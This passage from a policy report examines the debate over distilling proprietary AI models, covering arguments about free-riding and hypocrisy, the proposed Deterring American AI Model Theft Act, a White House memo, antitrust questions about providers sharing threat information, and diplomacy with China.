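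**Free-riding.** Anthropic argues on its help page that customers who train competing models are using its infrastructure and investment to compete directly with it. If copying were cheap enough, companies might spend less developing new models. Sokhansanj replies that the leading developers have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. He fears that if these developers could learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them, a few companies would gain even more power.

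The incentive argument would be stronger if copying quickly destroyed the original developer's profits. But a distilled model usually remains behind the model it learned from, and the original developer can sell its model in the meantime. Patent law also addresses free-riding, but it requires inventors to publish their inventions and protects them only temporarily. A permanent ban on learning from a secret model's answers would protect developers for longer than a patent does while requiring them to disclose less.

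**Ordinary competition.** Karim compares distillation to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later teaches a condensed course. Few people would call this theft. The comparison supports the view that learning from answers isn't wrong in itself. It fits the campaigns less well, because the student didn't break a promise not to teach, send thousands of note-takers under false names or pay with stolen cards.

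AI developers who object to distillation face the charge of a double standard, because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint about distillation beside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, illustrates the charge with a cat that reports another cat for fishing while standing on the same pier.

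The charge is hard to dismiss. The authors had copyright in their books, whereas the provider has none in most of its model's answers, so the authors had the better legal claim on that point. OpenAI may also train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but it forbids them to train a competing model on its model's answers. Anthropic is more consistent in its commercial terms, which bar it from training on customers' content.

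A developer accused of hypocrisy can reply that it objects to the deception, not to the learning. The judge in the authors' case drew a similar distinction in 2025, ruling that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. On this reasoning, a developer can condemn fake accounts without contradicting itself, but it will find it harder to explain why learning from its model's answers is theft when learning from a novel is fair use. Even if the developer is a hypocrite, the company it accuses may still have done something wrong.

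**Benefits to users and researchers.** Distillation helps smaller developers make cheap open models, which anyone can study and run. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Developers could get some of these benefits without breaking any terms by using teacher models whose licences allow distillation. In one of the earlier agent experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 was a better teacher than Claude Opus 4.6. But if only a closed model can solve a problem, a weaker model with a permissive licence can't replace it as the teacher.

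Anthropic warns that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures and that it can't monitor how people use those models. Experiments only partly support the warning about safety measures, since some student models lost their teacher's refusals while others learned them. Sokhansanj wants the government to study whether distillation makes models more dangerous and whether existing open models already offer the same help to people who want to misuse them.

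This objection concerns the student model's abilities rather than who owns what it learned, so it would apply equally if the student's developer had the provider's permission. The US government also has reasons to want fewer safeguards in some settings. Maldonado notes that the Defense Department, under its 2026 AI strategy, seeks models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. She considers distilling a lawfully licensed model for such purposes categorically different from fraudulent extraction, but wants the government to explain how its own practices fit the rules it proposes for others.

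## Government and industry responses

Existing law gives a provider little recourse against a developer that never accepted its terms. Since April 2026, US officials and members of Congress have proposed several ways to give providers more recourse. By December they had produced warnings, advice and draft laws, but apparently no penalty for distillation.

| Measure | Date (2026) | What it does | Position in December |
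|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | April 15 | Would create a public list of attackers and a path to sanctions | Through committee, no sign of a vote by the full House |
| NSTM-4, a White House memo | April 23 | Promises information, best practices and possible penalties | Partly carried out |
| Advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | September 8 | Names six companies and recommends defences | Voluntary advice |
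| Bill on federal guidance | October | Would have a standards agency advise companies | Proposed |
| Report by two House committees | November 20 | Recommends action on Chinese models and distillation | Recommendations only |

### The White House memo and the September advisory

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promises in NSTM-4 to tell US AI companies which foreign actors are attempting large-scale distillation and what tactics they use. It also promises to help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

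The September advisory partly kept the promises on information and best practices. It described the six companies' methods and recommended that providers monitor accounts more closely, share evidence with cloud platforms and alter the answers they give suspected distillers, though all of this is voluntary.

The promise of accountability is much vaguer. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a think tank that favours government action, criticises NSTM-4 for naming no legal powers and no enforcement plan. It also criticises the White House for leaving out chips, which distillers need in order to use the answers they collect. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad, and IAPS wants the Commerce Department to take this into account.

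In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill that would give more of the advisory work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bill would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). One of its sponsors told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

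### Whom H.R. 8283 would cover

Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train other models.

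Investigators could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Training that the provider permits is exempt. The penalties apply only to foreigners, but they cover any foreign company that carries out an attack, not just Chinese or Russian ones.

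| Case | Could the penalties apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company queries Claude through accounts with false names | Yes |
| A French university openly trains a chatbot on Claude's answers, against the terms | Yes, on a literal reading |
| A US company does the same | No |
| A Chinese company buys conversations that a reseller saved | Unclear, because the definition concerns querying |

In the last case, the bill could still apply to a foreign reseller, because it separately covers foreign businesses that knowingly provide accounts to get around a provider's regional restrictions. It exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the open internet.

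### The list, the Entity List vote and the sanctions

The government would have to determine who had carried out such attacks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would publish the names of those active "in the past year" on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List, where they could stay for up to five years. The original bill gave this work mainly to the State Department, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee moved nearly all of it to the Commerce Department before approving the bill.

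Within 210 days, an interagency committee would vote on whether to add attackers, and companies they own at least half of, to the Entity List. US suppliers need a licence to send controlled technology to companies on that list. The President could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze an attacker's property in the United States and ban Americans from doing business with the attacker. In the House text, the committee must vote but can vote no, and the President doesn't have to act, although the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes export controls and sanctions as if they would follow automatically.

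The deadlines also limit which attacks count. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, and the government took the full 180 days, the public list would reach back only to about the end of June 2026, which would exclude the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. The required Entity List vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, so on a literal reading it would exclude every campaign known today. The property freeze has no such time limit. The Commerce Department can already add companies to the Entity List, so the bill would mainly force it to make a decision.

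### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on April 22, IAPS reports. The Congressional Budget Office published its cost estimate on May 28. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

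Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists about 320 amendments for the House floor, and none of their descriptions mentions distillation or model extraction. Huizenga and Moolenaar both proposed amendments on other subjects. The closest AI amendment directs the Pentagon's AI office to prioritise tracking China's capabilities.

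The list doesn't rule out a provision in the main text of either version, and negotiators could still add one. The defence bill was still pending on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, called on Congress to pass it without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. A campaign to keep export control bills out could also block H.R. 8283, which belongs to a group of such bills.

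### Companies already on the Entity List

The United States does not appear to have sanctioned any company or put one on the Entity List for distillation. Two of the seven developers that Anthropic accused in September were already on the list for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping China modernise its military.

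If Anthropic is right, those listings didn't stop either company from getting Claude's answers. They restrict what US companies may supply, but a listed company can hide its identity by buying through a transfer station.

This doesn't prove that a listing for distillation would fail, because Zhipu and SenseTime had no reason to think that giving up distillation would get them off the list. A Just Security article argues that the threat of a penalty works best when the President can delay it, or drop it in return for better behaviour, so it favours optional sanctions over automatic ones. It also acknowledges a long history of disappointing US responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property, so Chinese companies may doubt that an optional penalty will ever be imposed.

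Another weakness of punishing individual companies is that if one developer distils an American model and publishes the resulting weights, every other developer can learn from them without querying the American model. The article cites research that found this kind of spread among Chinese laboratories.

### Objections to the bill

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the main criticisms. The definition relies partly on terms of service, so a company could change who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. Critics propose limiting the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would exclude the French university in the table above but still cover the fake accounts.

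The narrower definition would give up little, because false identities make the campaigns hard to stop. A supporter of the bill could reply that some extraction does harm without fraud. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, describes distillation as a loophole in the chip export controls. A Chinese company could use that loophole under its own name if a provider let it open an account, but the provider can close an account when it knows which company holds it.

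The critics also want explicit protection for safety research and open-source development. The bill calls authorised training a legitimate research method, but this does not protect researchers if the provider refuses permission. In practice, the government is unlikely to list a university. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few people and companies, and estimates that the extra work for federal agencies will require five full-time employees and $35 million through 2031.

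The public list could name a company without showing the logs used as evidence against it, because the government cannot publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. The bill also sets out no procedure for a company to contest its listing. According to 何, critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. That request seems modest, given that the September advisory described DeepSeek as using models before they were released.

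Just Security's partial answer is that the government already imposes sanctions based on secret records, and that the bill would at least require an unclassified report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. According to the article, the report would ideally show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the public record does not show. However, the report may have a classified annex, which could contain the most persuasive evidence.

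Industry groups object to the cost of compliance, especially for cloud companies, which would have to screen customers for links to listed developers. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that private costs would be well below $214 million a year, but that was before Anthropic accused Alibaba in June. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it does business with companies worldwide, so freezing its property would disrupt far more than freezing Moonshot's.

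### Sharing information between competitors

A reseller that Anthropic bans can open accounts with OpenAI the next day, so providers benefit from warning each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

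Competitors who exchange information or agree on whom to serve risk violating antitrust law. Courts judge many such arrangements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. According to the article, exchanges of narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably pass this test. A joint decision to refuse a customer would be riskier, especially if that customer wanted to build a competing model. Company lawyers have to assess each case, which slows providers down when they need to react within hours.

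The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. The two agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they stated that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress wrote similar protection into law in 2015. The article calls for the same two steps for distillation.

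IAPS is more cautious. It wants the government to first investigate whether legal barriers exist, and it warns that any exemption must preserve competition and privacy. Otherwise, providers might use a broad exemption to act together against small developers who had only broken the providers' terms.

H.R. 8283 contains no antitrust exemption. It would set up a confidential channel for providers to report attacks to the Commerce Department, but IAPS notes that the bill doesn't expressly let other agencies see those reports. IAPS also wants Congress to declare that the attackers have engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. This would make it easier to impose sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law without waiting for a court to decide whether distillation takes a trade secret.

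### Chinese models in American products

The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China is mostly about American companies that use Chinese open models. The two chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, from US networks.

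The report groups its recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing threat information, penalizing illicit extraction, and working with allies on lasting rules. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) adds that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models.

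Those measures could conflict with sanctions on Chinese developers. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese models. Just Security warns that blocking a developer's property would raise difficult questions for US companies that have built products on its open models, and recommends transition periods and licences for them. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the developer. A cheap American model of similar quality would give that company a reason to switch and reduce demand for distilled models.

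### Diplomacy

On April 24, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. IAPS saw President Trump's visit to China in May as a chance to connect distillation with chip exports. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by threatening countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

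The Just Security article proposes letting Chinese laboratories avoid sanctions if they end their campaigns and make commitments that the United States can verify. Verification would be difficult because resellers hide who sends the queries and a laboratory can buy the answers afterwards. An agreement to close the resellers' account networks might be easier to check, because providers can see when traffic from these networks falls.

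Other governments could help with the networks outside China. H.R. 8283 would require a plan for working with allies, and 何 mentions Britain, Japan, Canada and France as possible partners for common rules. 何 also advises policymakers in Taiwan to learn from the US dispute in case they face a similar choice between protecting intellectual property and keeping research open.
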